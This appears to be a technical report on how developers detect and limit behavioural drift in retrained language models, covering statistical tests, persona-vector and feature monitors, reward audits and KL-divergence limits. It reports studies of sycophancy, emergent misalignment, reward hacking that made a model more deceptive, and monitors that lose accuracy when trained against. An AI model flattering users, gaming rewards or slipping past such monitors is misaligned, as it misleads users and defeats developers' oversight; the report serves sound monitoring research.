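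With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% when the model's weights were stored at lower precision to save money or a hidden statistical watermark was added to its text. The test also detected fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples. When the researchers trained a model on code and tested it on continuing Wikipedia paragraphs, they detected the change more than half the time after 42 training steps. A probe set can therefore reveal that a model has been retrained even when the prompts are unrelated to the new data.

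Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and found that 11 gave answers distributed differently from those of the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. (Percy Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine providers, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this.)

The distance between two versions' answers is a poor measure of how much worse one version is. On programming tasks, it explained only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between versions. If two versions both fail nearly every task, their answers can still be far apart because they fail in different ways.

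An equality test suits a customer who has been promised an unchanged model. A developer that has just retrained a model already knows it has changed, and with enough answers the test will detect a change after almost every update. The developer needs to know which behaviours changed, in which direction and by how much.

### How many answers are enough

Suppose the old version flatters users in 5% of its answers and the new one in 8%. With n answers from each version, the standard error of the difference is the square root of (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92)/n, or of 0.1211/n. For an 80% chance of detecting a change at the 5% significance level, the change has to be 2.8 standard errors. (Of these, 1.96 are needed to reach significance and 0.84 to do so 80% of the time.) Solving for n gives

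n = 2.8² × 0.1211 / 0.03² ≈ 1,055 answers per version.

This figure assumes that the answers are independent, which requires giving each version about 1,055 different prompts. Asking 30 prompts 35 times each produces almost as many answers but much less information, because answers to the same prompt tend to be similar. In Kaplan's data, similarity among the wordings of a question multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. A threefold increase here would raise the requirement to about 3,200 answers.

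Kaplan makes the same criticism of studies of emergent misalignment, which often report rates below 1%. Distinguishing 0.4% from 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model. Betley and colleagues' main test had eight questions, and repeating them thousands of times would not produce thousands of independent answers. This limitation matters less for the large effect they found in GPT-4o than for small differences between models.

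### Checking after every update

Cursor's five-hour loop allows about 1,750 updates a year. If the company tested each one at the 5% level and the model's behaviour never changed, it would get nearly 90 false alarms. Checking a single test repeatedly as the answers arrive also raises the false alarm rate, to about 19% for ten equally spaced checks at the 5% level.

CUSUM (cumulative sum) is designed for continuous checking. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it for industrial inspection in 1954, and *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) draws on his work. To watch for a rise in flattering answers from 5% to 8%, the developer keeps a running total. Each flattering answer adds log(0.08/0.05), or 0.470, and every other answer subtracts 0.032. If the total would fall below zero, the developer sets it to zero.

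While the true rate is 5%, the total falls by an average of 0.007 per answer and so stays near zero. If the rate rises to 8%, the total gains an average of 0.0081 per answer. With an alarm threshold of 11.5, the total reaches the threshold about 1,400 answers after the change (11.5/0.0081). False alarms occur on average at most once every e^11.5 answers, or about 100,000.

That guarantee is very conservative. A closer calculation for this example gives about one false alarm per 17 million answers. A threshold of 6.4 would still keep false alarms to about one per 100,000 answers and cut the wait to about 800 answers. A developer can find a suitable threshold by simulating the monitor on unchanged data.

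CUSUM also depends on the size of the change it is set to detect. If flattery rises only to 6%, the total falls by an average of 0.002 per answer, so this monitor would seldom raise an alarm. The developer could run a second monitor set for a smaller rise, but it would take longer to respond. Both need an accurate estimate of the old rate. If that rate were really 6.5%, they would eventually raise an alarm even if behaviour had not changed.

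An anytime-valid test lets the developer check after every answer and stop at any time, while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a fixed limit. In one such test, the developer bets imaginary money against the claim that the rate of flattering answers is still 5%. The money starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.6 after each flattering answer and by about 0.968 after every other answer. If the rate is still 5%, these bets are fair, since 0.05 × 1.6 + 0.95 × 0.968 ≈ 1. A theorem by Jean Ville then guarantees that the money has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so the developer can raise the alarm at that point. If the rate is 8% from the start, the money reaches 20 after about 370 answers on average.

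This test works well for judging an update that has just happened, but badly if the change comes late. After 10,000 unchanged answers the money has typically shrunk to about e^−70, and detecting a rise to 8% would then take about 9,000 more answers. CUSUM avoids this by resetting its total to zero, but it can raise occasional false alarms for as long as it runs.

*Anytime Validity is Free* (2025) proves that any test with a fixed sample size has an anytime-valid version that gives the same verdict at the end. At each point, the developer calculates the probability that the planned test would end in an alarm if the remaining answers came from an unchanged model. A developer who stops early gets that probability instead of a verdict.

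For a retrained model, it is often more useful to test whether behaviour has changed enough to matter than whether it has changed at all. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) classifies an update as improved, worsened or negligible, where negligible means accuracy changed by no more than a chosen tolerance. People label one prompt at a time, while an AI judge predicts the remaining labels and helps choose which prompt to label next. The method runs four betting tests at once and stops when their combined results support one of the three decisions. The chance of a wrong decision stays below a chosen limit whenever the labelling ends.

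Zhou and colleagues show that having people check mainly the prompts on which the judge is unsure can increase the number of labels a test needs. If people rarely check the prompts on which the judge is confident, each label they collect for those prompts has to stand for many unchecked ones. The test gathers evidence by placing bets, and one unexpected label could wipe out its money, so it has to bet small and gathers evidence slowly. In their simulations, a standard method of this kind needed more labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. Their own method checks confident predictions more often, and it needed fewer labels than every alternative they tried.

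### Rare behaviour

If a harmful behaviour occurs in 0.02% of conversations, a random sample of 500 conversations has about a 90% chance of containing no examples of it, since 0.9998^500 is about 0.90. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the developer needs to sample about 15,000 conversations. Under the same assumptions as before, detecting that the rate has doubled to 0.04% requires about 118,000 conversations from each version.

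Sampling only from the affected group greatly reduces these numbers. Suppose the 0.02% comes entirely from a group that makes up 2% of users, and that 1% of the group's conversations are affected. A sample of 300 conversations from that group then has a 95% chance of including a case. However, the developer has to suspect the right group, and real conversations may not identify it as clearly as the background notes did in Williams and colleagues' experiments.

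Software can also screen every conversation. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of harmful conversations and 1% of harmless ones. If 200 of a million conversations are harmful, it will flag about 180 of them, along with about 10,000 harmless ones. Someone would then need to read only 170 randomly chosen flagged conversations for a 95% chance of finding a harmful one, compared with 15,000 chosen from all conversations. But the number of flags is a poor measure of drift. If the harmful behaviour doubled, the share of conversations flagged would rise only from 1.02% to 1.04%, and a slight change in the classifier's error rates could hide that increase or produce a similar one.

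### Locating the change

A small overall rise can come from a large rise in one part of the data, as when creature words were concentrated among users of one ChatGPT personality. Suppose a probe set covers five topics equally, and flattery has risen from 5% to 20% on relationship advice but nowhere else. The overall rate rises from 5% to 8%, which takes 1,055 answers per version to detect. Testing relationship advice alone takes only about 72 answers per version.

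The developer usually doesn't know which topic to test, and testing all of them makes a false alarm more likely. If 40 combinations of topic and user group are each tested at the 5% level, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87%. The simplest correction is to divide the significance level by the number of tests. With five topics tested at 1% each, the developer needs about 108 answers per topic from each version. That is about 540 answers per version, half as many as the overall test needs.

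Another safeguard is to confirm a suspicious result with new prompts. Kaplan chose self-interest for his main experiments because it had fallen by about 18 points in the preliminary one. When he repeated the comparison with new questions, it fell by 12 points. Some shrinkage is normal, because the behaviour that stands out in a first search often does so partly by chance.

Comparing outputs from live conversations takes an extra step because the mix of users can change. In the earlier example of heart reactions, the overall rate rose by about 40% only because companionship chats had become more common. The developer can correct for this by calculating the rate within each topic and weighting those rates by the old mix of topics. In that example, the corrected rate would be unchanged. This correction works only for differences between users that the developer has recorded.

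### Why the previous version is the wrong yardstick

Suppose the share of flattering answers rises from 5% to 8% over six updates, by half a percentage point each time. With 1,055 answers from each version, a test comparing consecutive versions would detect a change only about 7% or 8% of the time, barely more than its 5% false-positive rate. Comparing the sixth update with the original would detect the rise 80% of the time. Detecting the first half-point rise as reliably would take about 31,000 answers from each version.

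Version disagreement doesn't measure total drift when developers calculate it only between consecutive versions. If 1% of outcomes change at each of 20 updates, the first and last versions may differ on as many as 20% of prompts if the changes affect different prompts each time, or on none if the same outcomes keep changing back and forth. A CUSUM monitor also misses slow drift if the developer resets its baseline after every update.

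The developer should therefore keep an early version and run it beside each new one. Saved scores from the early version are not enough, because a later classifier may apply the same rule differently and a new server can shift the results by itself. Kaplan recommends also keeping every reply, so that a better classifier can score both old and new ones. Over a long period, comparison with the early version will also show changes that the developer intended, which is another reason to track each behaviour separately.

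### From a detected change to its cause

In February 2024 ChatGPT began mixing Spanish into English answers and repeating itself in loops, changes obvious enough to notice without a statistical test. OpenAI soon announced that it had identified the problem, but it had not explained the cause when Cawley (2024) wrote *ChatGPT Is Acting Weird and No One Knows Why*. James Zou, whose study of GPT-4 had appeared the year before, named feedback from millions of users as one big source of potential changes in the model. That was a reasonable hypothesis about ChatGPT in general, but nobody could tell from the strange answers alone whether retraining or a software fault had caused them.

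Anthropic's September 2025 account of its serving faults shows that a system's outputs can change for reasons other than training. A sufficiently sensitive probe set would have detected a real difference in Claude's answers, but it would have been wrong to attribute that difference to the most recent round of training, however strong the statistical evidence that the answers had changed.

A developer can separate the possible causes of a change in behaviour by swapping one part of the system at a time. Suppose flattery rose from 5% to 8% after an update that changed both the weights and the system prompt. The developer would run all four combinations of old and new weights with old and new prompts on the same probe set.

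| | Old system prompt | New system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 5% | 7.5% |
| New weights | 5.5% | 8% |

In this invented example, the new prompt adds 2.5 points with either set of weights, and retraining adds half a point. The two causes can also interact. For example, if the new weights respond more strongly to the new prompt, there is no single correct way to divide the change between them. Detecting faults that affect only some servers also requires comparing servers, because a test run on an unaffected server will miss them.

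Outsiders can seldom make these swaps. Kaplan describes a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A provider can attach an existing name to updated weights, so the researchers could establish that behaviour had changed but not what OpenAI had altered.

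Even when the new weights cause a change in behaviour, the user signals in the training data may not be the reason. Kaplan's versions trained on correct medical advice also became less likely to refuse harmful requests, by 19 percentage points for Llama and by 31 for Qwen with reasoning off. (He had not planned these comparisons in advance.) Someone who compared the model trained on harmful advice only with the original would have blamed the harmful content for some of the damage that fine-tuning did by itself. To measure the effect of user ratings, a developer would similarly have to train a second version on the same prompts for the same number of steps, but without the reward from users. The developer should train each version more than once with different random starting points, because two runs on identical data can produce models that behave differently.

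## Can a change be seen inside the model or in its training data?

A developer with access to a model's weights can look for a change before it appears in the model's answers. As a language model reads a text, each of its layers computes several thousand numbers, called activations, for every token. Retraining changes these numbers, and some of the changes correspond to traits such as flattery. The developer can compare the activations of two versions of the model, or use a model's activations to search new data before training on it.

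### A direction for each trait

In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues, in work with Anthropic, introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activation space that correspond to traits. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), software can extract a persona vector using only a written description of the trait.

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, describe a close variant in detail. For each trait, they write five system prompts that ask for it and five that ask for the opposite. They pair every prompt with the same 30 questions and record one layer's activations just before the model starts its answer, which gives 150 sets of numbers on each side. They then average each side, subtract one average from the other and scale the result to a length of one. The subject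 matter of the questions largely cancels out, because both sides share it. (The original persona vectors use activations from the model's written answers instead.)

Suppose a layer had only two activations, which averaged (5, 1) with sycophantic prompts and (2, −3) with the opposite ones. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). To score a version of the model, the developer runs neutral prompts through it, multiplies its two average activations by 0.6 and 0.8 respectively, and adds the results. An old version at (1, 2) scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, and a new one at (2, 3) scores 3.6, so the model has moved 1.4 towards sycophancy. The developer can score a training example the same way, using the model's activations as it processes the example.

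### How well the readings match behaviour

Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned four open models, with 7 to 9 billion weights each, on seven datasets. Every ten training steps, they measured each model's position along seven trait directions, including honesty, sycophancy and power-seeking. They also tested how often it gave misaligned answers, and called a version dangerous if the rate exceeded 6%. They fitted a statistical model relating the trait measurements to behaviour on four of the datasets, then tested it on 468 versions trained on the other three.

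| What the monitor measured | Dangerous versions missed | Other versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One persona vector, for "evil" | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Overall size of the change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The single persona vector flagged nearly all the dangerous versions but also raised many false alarms. Harmless training can also move a trait reading substantially. The researchers trained each model on dangerous advice about extreme sports and, separately, on harmless answers to the same questions. In Llama, the harmless answers moved the readings 72% as far as the dangerous ones did, although fewer than 0.5% of the resulting model's answers were misaligned. The seven-trait monitor still distinguished most of the versions because the balance between traits differed.

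Kaplan found a similar problem with Qwen3.5-9B. Training on correct medical advice shifted the model's internal reading for power-seeking, although its answers did not become more self-interested. Harmful content added a further shift about half as large. Two training runs on the same data also differed by up to about a fifth of the full shift. Internal readings therefore need a matched comparison version and repeated training runs, just as output tests do.

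The readings gave little advance warning. Of 24 runs that became dangerous, Nghiem and colleagues' monitor flagged four before the behaviour crossed the threshold, 16 at the same check and four afterwards. Its main advantage is that each check takes little work, because the model only has to process 115 prompts and nobody has to grade any answers. The developer can save the more laborious output tests for versions that the monitor flags.

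Internal readings can also reveal a change that the usual output test misses. The version of Qwen that Kaplan trained on 75% harmful advice seemed unchanged when tested with its reasoning on, but its internal power-seeking reading had moved 71% of the way towards the reading for the version trained entirely on harmful advice. Testing the outputs with reasoning off also exposed the change, so in this case the internal reading wasn't needed to detect it.

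Building the monitor requires examples of the harm it is meant to detect. When Nghiem and colleagues left the three harmful-advice datasets out of its training, the monitor still missed only 7.6% of dangerous versions. When they also left out extreme sports, it missed 68%. To watch for drift caused by user ratings, a company would probably need some versions that had already drifted that way. The experiments used supervised fine-tuning, and the researchers leave open whether the readings behave similarly in reinforcement learning.

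### Looking for features nobody named

A persona vector measures only a trait that someone thought to look for. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the standard method cannot extract vectors for some traits, though using a vector from a related fine-tuned model can solve this.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). This is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few directions at a time, called features, chosen from a very large collection. Their autoencoder learned 2.1 million features from part of GPT-4o's pre-training data, before anyone had decided which features mattered.

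The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers about subjects such as car maintenance, which made it misaligned on unrelated questions. They gave the model 44 prompts before and after this training and ranked the model's features by how much their activity rose. They then added each of the top 1,000 to the original model's activations and kept the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers. Subtracting these ten features made the misaligned models behave better, which is evidence that the features helped cause the misalignment.

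To interpret the features, the researchers read the texts that activated them most. The strongest feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Several others responded to sarcasm. The rise in the toxic persona feature correctly distinguished all the misaligned models they compared from the rest.

The feature also became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the team's misalignment test still gave a score of 0%. The score first rose above 0% at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. In a separate experiment, a model trained to cheat on coding problems scored 0% on the same test, but its toxic persona feature was more active than before, and it had become more deceptive on other tests. These results are the best evidence so far that internal measurements can give an early warning. But the misalignment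 test used only 44 prompts, so it could have missed a low rate of bad behaviour that a larger test of outputs might have found.

Wang and colleagues knew what they were looking for and had prompts that elicited it. When they ranked the features using only the training data, the toxic persona and three sarcastic ones were still in the top 100, but someone would have had to recognise them among the others. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) narrows the search by subtracting the changes in a second model fine-tuned on harmless data about the same subject, which removes features that rise only because of the subject.

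### Subtracting one version from another

A developer can also compare activations without a list of traits or features. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text through a model before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They then found the words this difference most resembled, and added a magnified copy of it to the fine-tuned model's activations to see what the model would write.

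One of the researchers' models had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. They measured the difference that training had made on unrelated web text, then amplified it and asked the model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. The model produced something about "cozy cat coffee". The researchers think the model had overfitted, because every training example shared a theme and the model could fit them better by representing that theme all the time.

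They tested the method on 33 fine-tuned models by asking GPT-5 to work out what each had been trained for. With the activation results and five questions to each model, GPT-5 identified the broad aim for 91% of the models. Without those results, it identified the aim for 39%, even with 50 questions. In a smaller test, the method worked about as well when they compared the fine-tuned model with the raw model from before chat training, so a developer might be able to use it to compare the current version with a much older one.

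The traces are weaker when training conditions are closer to those of a real product. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training examples weakened them substantially, and when there was as much unrelated text as training data, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the aim of the training. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. Training on user ratings covers thousands of subjects, so it may leave just as little trace, unless it rewards something like flattery across all of them. Minder and colleagues did not test that case.

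### Finding the examples responsible

A developer who has a direction for sycophancy can use it to score every training example and remove the worst before training starts. *Concept Influence* (2026) found that filters based on directions reduced sycophancy in two small models more than influence functions did, an older technique that estimates each example's effect on the trained model. On two of the datasets, the best filter for Qwen accounted for how the model already behaved. This makes sense, because training on a reply no more flattering than the model's usual ones will not make it flatter more.

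The problem may be harder to isolate in ordinary preference data than in those datasets, which were known to cause misalignment. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tried a filter that had previously reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63%. The filter measures how a model's average activations change during DPO, the method that trains on pairs of better and worse replies, then flags pairs in which the difference between the two replies points in the same direction. Removing 60,000 pairs did not reduce sycophancy.

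The paper concludes that the cause is spread thinly across the data. The filter's scores may also have failed to capture what each pair taught the model. If they had captured it, removing the highest-scoring pairs should have weakened even a thinly spread effect.

Scores for whole datasets may be more useful than scores for single examples. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) projects the data from every stage of training onto a sycophancy direction, to see which stage activates it most. It first checks that adding the direction makes the model more sycophantic and subtracting it makes the model less so. A high score can suggest which data to investigate, but it does not prove that the data caused the behaviour.

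### Steering during training

A developer can also use a persona vector to stop a model learning an unwanted trait. Preventative steering adds the trait's vector to the model's activations during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. For example, if fitting the training examples requires three units of sycophancy and the developer supplies two, the weights only have to learn one, which remains after the developer removes the vector.

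Chen and Arditi recommended the method because it preserved models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, also measured its effect on refusals. They fine-tuned three models, with and without steering, on data that taught either sycophancy or hallucination (making things up). Without steering, the models scored between 89% and 100% for the trait they had been taught. The table shows the results at the strongest setting. Harmful compliance is how often a model complies with HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

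| | Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy after steering | 59.8% | 27.9% | 76.4% |
| Harmful compliance, without and with steering | 20% / 14% | 8.2% / 11.9% | 48% / 48% |
| Hallucination after steering | 77.3% | 94.6% | 70.0% |
| Harmful compliance, without and with steering | 72.3% / 4.4% | 61.0% / 22.0% | 91.2% / 6.3% |

Steering only partly suppressed the traits. It had little effect on general knowledge, since MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 percentage points as the researchers changed its strength. But steering against hallucination changed refusals far more than it changed hallucination. Much of the change in refusals probably came from repairing damage that the hallucination data had done. Steering against sycophancy had smaller effects, which depended on the test. In the largest model, harmful compliance on HarmBench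 stayed at 48%, while compliance with unsafe prompts from another test rose from 42% to 59%. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) restricts what a model learns from its preference data by adding a penalty to DPO when the model's preference for one reply over another depends on the sycophancy direction. The model can still represent that a reply agrees with the user, but training discourages it from preferring the reply for that reason. In models with 7 to 32 billion weights, the penalty reduced sycophancy without changes to the data and preserved general abilities, where changing only the data or the training objective had failed.

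### Auditing the reward

A developer can also look for the cause of a change by examining the rewards used in training, which requires no access to activations. OpenAI traced its models' mentions of goblins by checking which reward gave higher scores to responses that mentioned them than to other responses for the same task.

Comparing responses to the same task matters because some tasks earn higher scores than others. Suppose that 100 responses about fantasy games all score 0.8, and half of them mention goblins. Another 100 responses, about tax, all score 0.4, and one mentions goblins. Across both tasks, the responses that mention goblins average 0.79 and the rest average 0.53, even though mentioning goblins makes no difference to the score within either task.

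The size of the difference helps predict drift. With β = 0.05, as in the earlier examples, a reward that scores goblin responses 0.02 higher would multiply the odds of a goblin by e^0.4, or about 1.5. If each version becomes the reference for the next, six rounds would multiply the odds by 11.

A reward may also be higher for responses with goblins because those responses are more playful in other ways. To check whether the goblin itself raises the score, the developer can replace it with a plain word and score the otherwise unchanged response again. The same test would work for a reward model trained on users' hearts, by deleting the goodbye from a reply. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) recommends auditing the written rubrics of AI judges as well as the preference data, since a rubric can also favour sycophantic replies.

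Like persona vectors, a reward audit needs a suspect. OpenAI knew which words to look for because users and staff had noticed them.

### Directions need rechecking after an update

A vector taken from one version of a model may not work on later ones. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors from early in training could generally still steer the finished chat models, but early vectors for "evil" had almost no effect on one of them, Apertus-8B. Even when a vector still steers a later version, its readings can be on a different scale. Nghiem and colleagues set their monitor's thresholds using training that adjusted only a small set of added weights. When they trained all the weights instead, the monitor missed about 22% of dangerous versions.

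Their monitor failed worst on models that were already misaligned when monitoring began, and recalibrating it did not make the results reliable again. A company should therefore take its first readings before it has trained the model on user signals for many rounds.

Training against a direction can also make it unreliable for monitoring. When Fel and colleagues penalised a model's internal signs of reward hacking, the hacking stopped, but in some runs their original detector also became much less accurate. A new detector fitted to the trained model could usually still find these signs. A developer who uses a direction in training should therefore refit the detector after each update and not take a low reading from the old one as proof that the behaviour has gone.

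Outsiders can do little of this with a closed model, because they don't have its weights or the developer's rewards and training data. Kaplan suggests that they can learn much of what the internal readings would show by testing a reasoning model with its reasoning switched off, if the provider allows it.

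## How far can limits on training hold behaviour in place?

Developers can limit how far training moves the model instead of looking for drift afterwards. They usually do this by limiting the KL divergence between the new version and a reference model. Unlike a probe set, this limit covers every behaviour at once, including those nobody thought to test. Its protection depends largely on which prompts and reference model the developers use.

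### What a KL limit guarantees

Suppose that flattery makes up a share p of the reference model's answers to some prompt and a share q of the new version's. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory,

|q − p| ≤ √(KL/2).

At 0.02 nats, the right-hand side is √0.01, or 0.1. The rate of flattery, or of any other behaviour, can therefore rise or fall by at most 10 percentage points.

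A sharper bound takes account of the starting rate. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, split the divergence between two mixtures into one part for the change in the mixing proportions and another for changes within each component. If the components are flattering answers and all other answers, the second part cannot be negative, so

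KL ≥ q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The table shows the highest rate that this allows.

| Rate in the reference model | Limit of 0.02 nats | Limit of 0.1 nats | Limit of 1 nat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 72% | 100% |
| 5% | 9.9% | 17% | 56% |
| 0.01% | 0.63% | 2.3% | 16% |

Pinsker's inequality is nearly exact for behaviour that starts at a rate of 50%, but very loose for rare behaviour. At a KL divergence of 0.02 nats, it would allow a one-in-10,000 behaviour to reach 10%. The sharper limit is 0.63%, which is still 63 times the original rate. At about 9.2 nats, the natural logarithm of 10,000, the behaviour can become certain.

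These figures apply to whole responses, while training software often reports an average per token. One reinforcement learning run by Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, kept its estimated divergence below about 0.0019 nats per token. Its responses averaged roughly 770 tokens, so the total could be almost 1.5 nats, enough to let a behaviour rise from 5% to more than half of all answers. (The researchers treat the estimate only as a diagnostic, because they did not sample tokens in quite the way it assumes.)

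Most developers use a penalty on divergence, which guarantees less than a fixed limit. If reward minus the penalty is higher at the end of a run than at the start, the divergence is at most the gain in reward divided by β. In the earlier examples, where flattery's advantage is 0.1 and β = 0.05, this bound is 2 nats. But the bound rises if the model finds a way to earn far more reward. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) had this problem in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. Once their model found a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this kept the model from learning at all. They enforced a fixed limit on divergence instead.

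### Large changes on a few prompts

Developers usually average KL divergence over many prompts. If a behaviour with a one-in-10,000 chance becomes certain on 2% of prompts and nothing changes on the rest, the average is 0.02 × 9.2, or about 0.18 nats. A chatbot could therefore always encourage the harmful wishes of a vulnerable 2% of users, like those Williams and colleagues simulated, and still have a low average divergence. Pinsker's inequality still limits the average rate of the behaviour, which has risen by only two percentage points, but that limit doesn't protect the affected users.

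Even a tight limit can leave room for reward hacking, such as the extra goodbyes Han and colleagues found in Meta's chatbot. By the sharper bound, a rise in goodbyes from 0.72% to 2.8% of replies needs only about 0.017 nats, so a tight limit of 0.02 nats would not have ruled it out.

The guarantee also applies only to the prompts on which the developer measures divergence. Latif and colleagues trained their models with a safety instruction in the system prompt and tested them without it. They point out that a small divergence with the instruction does not limit the change in behaviour without it. Similarly, a company that measures divergence only on this month's traffic has no guarantee about requests that users rarely make. It could set separate limits for each topic and user group, but only for those it can identify.

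### Fixed and moving references

A system like Cursor's Composer, with a new version every five hours, goes through about 33 updates a week. If each update stays within 0.0002 nats of the previous version, it can shift any behaviour's rate by at most one percentage point. Over the week, the rate could shift by up to 33 points.

KL divergences do not add up so simply. Cohen and colleagues prove that two models can both be as close as you like to a third but infinitely far from each other. *On the Properties of Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions* (2021) describes a partial remedy for bell-shaped distributions, but a language model's responses don't have that form. Changes in a probability do add up, so a developer can convert each divergence to percentage points and sum those. *Noise Space Learning for VLA Adaptation* (2026), a robotics paper, gives an example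 in which K equal steps in one direction produce K² times the divergence of a single step. Here that would be 33² × 0.0002, or 0.22 nats, which Pinsker's inequality converts back to 33 percentage points.

The 33-point shift is a worst case, in which every update pushes the same behaviour in the same direction as hard as the limit allows. If the direction varied at random, the typical shift would be about six points at most, but users' preferences can push steadily in one direction. A behaviour that started at a rate of 5% could reach only about 28% even in the worst case, because the same divergence allows a smaller change at low rates.

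If the original model stays as the reference, the same limit of 0.0002 nats keeps the 5% behaviour below 5.5% however many updates follow. However, the limit then restricts everything the system learns. Suppose a coding assistant has tested the code in only 0.1% of its answers, and the developer wants to raise that to 90%. That change requires a KL divergence of at least 5.9 nats. A limit loose enough to allow it would also let an equally rare harmful behaviour reach 90%, because KL divergence does not distinguish good changes from bad ones.

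A frozen reference can also restrict which behaviours the model can learn. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan analyse one method whose target is a reweighted version of such a reference, and find that it can only keep or reweight behaviours the reference already has. This restriction would matter more for a coding assistant each time programming tools changed.

Limiting how far a model's weights can move may hinder improvement less in practice than in principle. Latif and colleagues, who note that such a limit restricts improvement as much as harm, tested a method that pulls the weights back towards their starting values at every training step. When they trained a model to be safer, its rate of unsafe responses fell from 15.4% to 9.9% with this pull, but only to 13.8% without it. The model trained with the pull also solved 185 of 200 maths problems, compared with 186 before training. Each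 figure comes from a single training run, so the evidence is weak.

A developer can also penalise divergence from both the original model and the previous version. Suppose each penalty has a weight of 0.025 and flattery again has a reward advantage of 0.1. If each round of training reaches the optimum, flattery rises from 5% to 28%, 51% and 64% in the first three rounds and levels off at 74%. With a penalty of 0.05 on divergence from the previous version alone, it reached 96% by the third round and would have kept rising. Of the two penalties, only the one on divergence from the original affects the final level, while the other slows the change.

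### Reward over-optimisation

Even a change within the limit can make a model worse, because the reward is only a proxy for what the developer wants. In reward over-optimisation, further training raises the proxy reward while performance on the real objective falls.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models to imitate its ratings, optimised a language model's answers against the small ones, and scored the results with the large one. At first both scores rose. Then the large model's score began to fall while the small model's kept rising. When the language model picked the best of several answers, the large model's score followed the curve

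gain = d(a − bd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b depend on the reward model. If a is 1 and b is 0.2, for example, the gain peaks at 6.25 nats and is back to zero at 25. Larger reward models delayed the fall. In their reinforcement learning experiments, a KL penalty did not measurably improve the true score at a given divergence, so it worked much like stopping early. The models are now old and the exact curves may not carry over to current ones, but the problem remains that a KL limit can't show where the peak is.

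Cohen and colleagues later showed that a model may need little divergence to learn a bad habit. They trained a model to write a teacher's lines in a conversation and rewarded it for positive sentiment in the student's replies. Over each 256-token conversation, the model could diverge from its reference by a total of 20 nats. It learned to say nothing, which earned a reward of 0.5, halfway up the scale, if the student said nothing either. The model used much of the 20 nats on the first few silences. After those, the reference model also gave silence a high probability, so staying silent added almost no further divergence.

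With a budget of 10 nats, the model learned the same habit less completely. A second language model judged the conversations, and preferred the original model's to those from the smaller budget about 85% of the time and to those from the larger budget 89% of the time. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silences were at least as frequent, although the average divergence per token was lower.

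The researchers' explanation is that a model trained to imitate people can't entirely rule out simple behaviour in unfamiliar situations, even if no person would behave that way. Reinforcement learning can then amplify the small probability the model gives to that behaviour. A divergence budget of ten nats is enough to let a model always do something that the reference model does once in 22,000 conversations. The reward in this experiment was crude, and the team discarded one of the four runs with the smaller budget because it had learned too little. The result shows that a divergence budget can fail in this way, but not how often it would fail for ordinary chatbots.

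### Measures other than KL divergence

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes penalising changes in a system's occupancy measure, which records how often the system encounters each situation and what it does there. Small changes in a chatbot's individual replies can lead to very different conversations after ten turns, and an occupancy measure captures that difference.

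They also replace KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which is (q − p)²/(p(1 − p)) for a behaviour whose probability changes from p to q. Raising flattery from 5% to 28% gives a chi-squared divergence of about 1.1, compared with 0.28 nats of KL. Making a one-in-10,000 behaviour certain gives 9,999, compared with 9.2 nats. If that change affects only 2% of prompts, the average across all prompts is still about 200, so a limit on chi-squared divergence is much harder to meet by concentrating harm on a few users.

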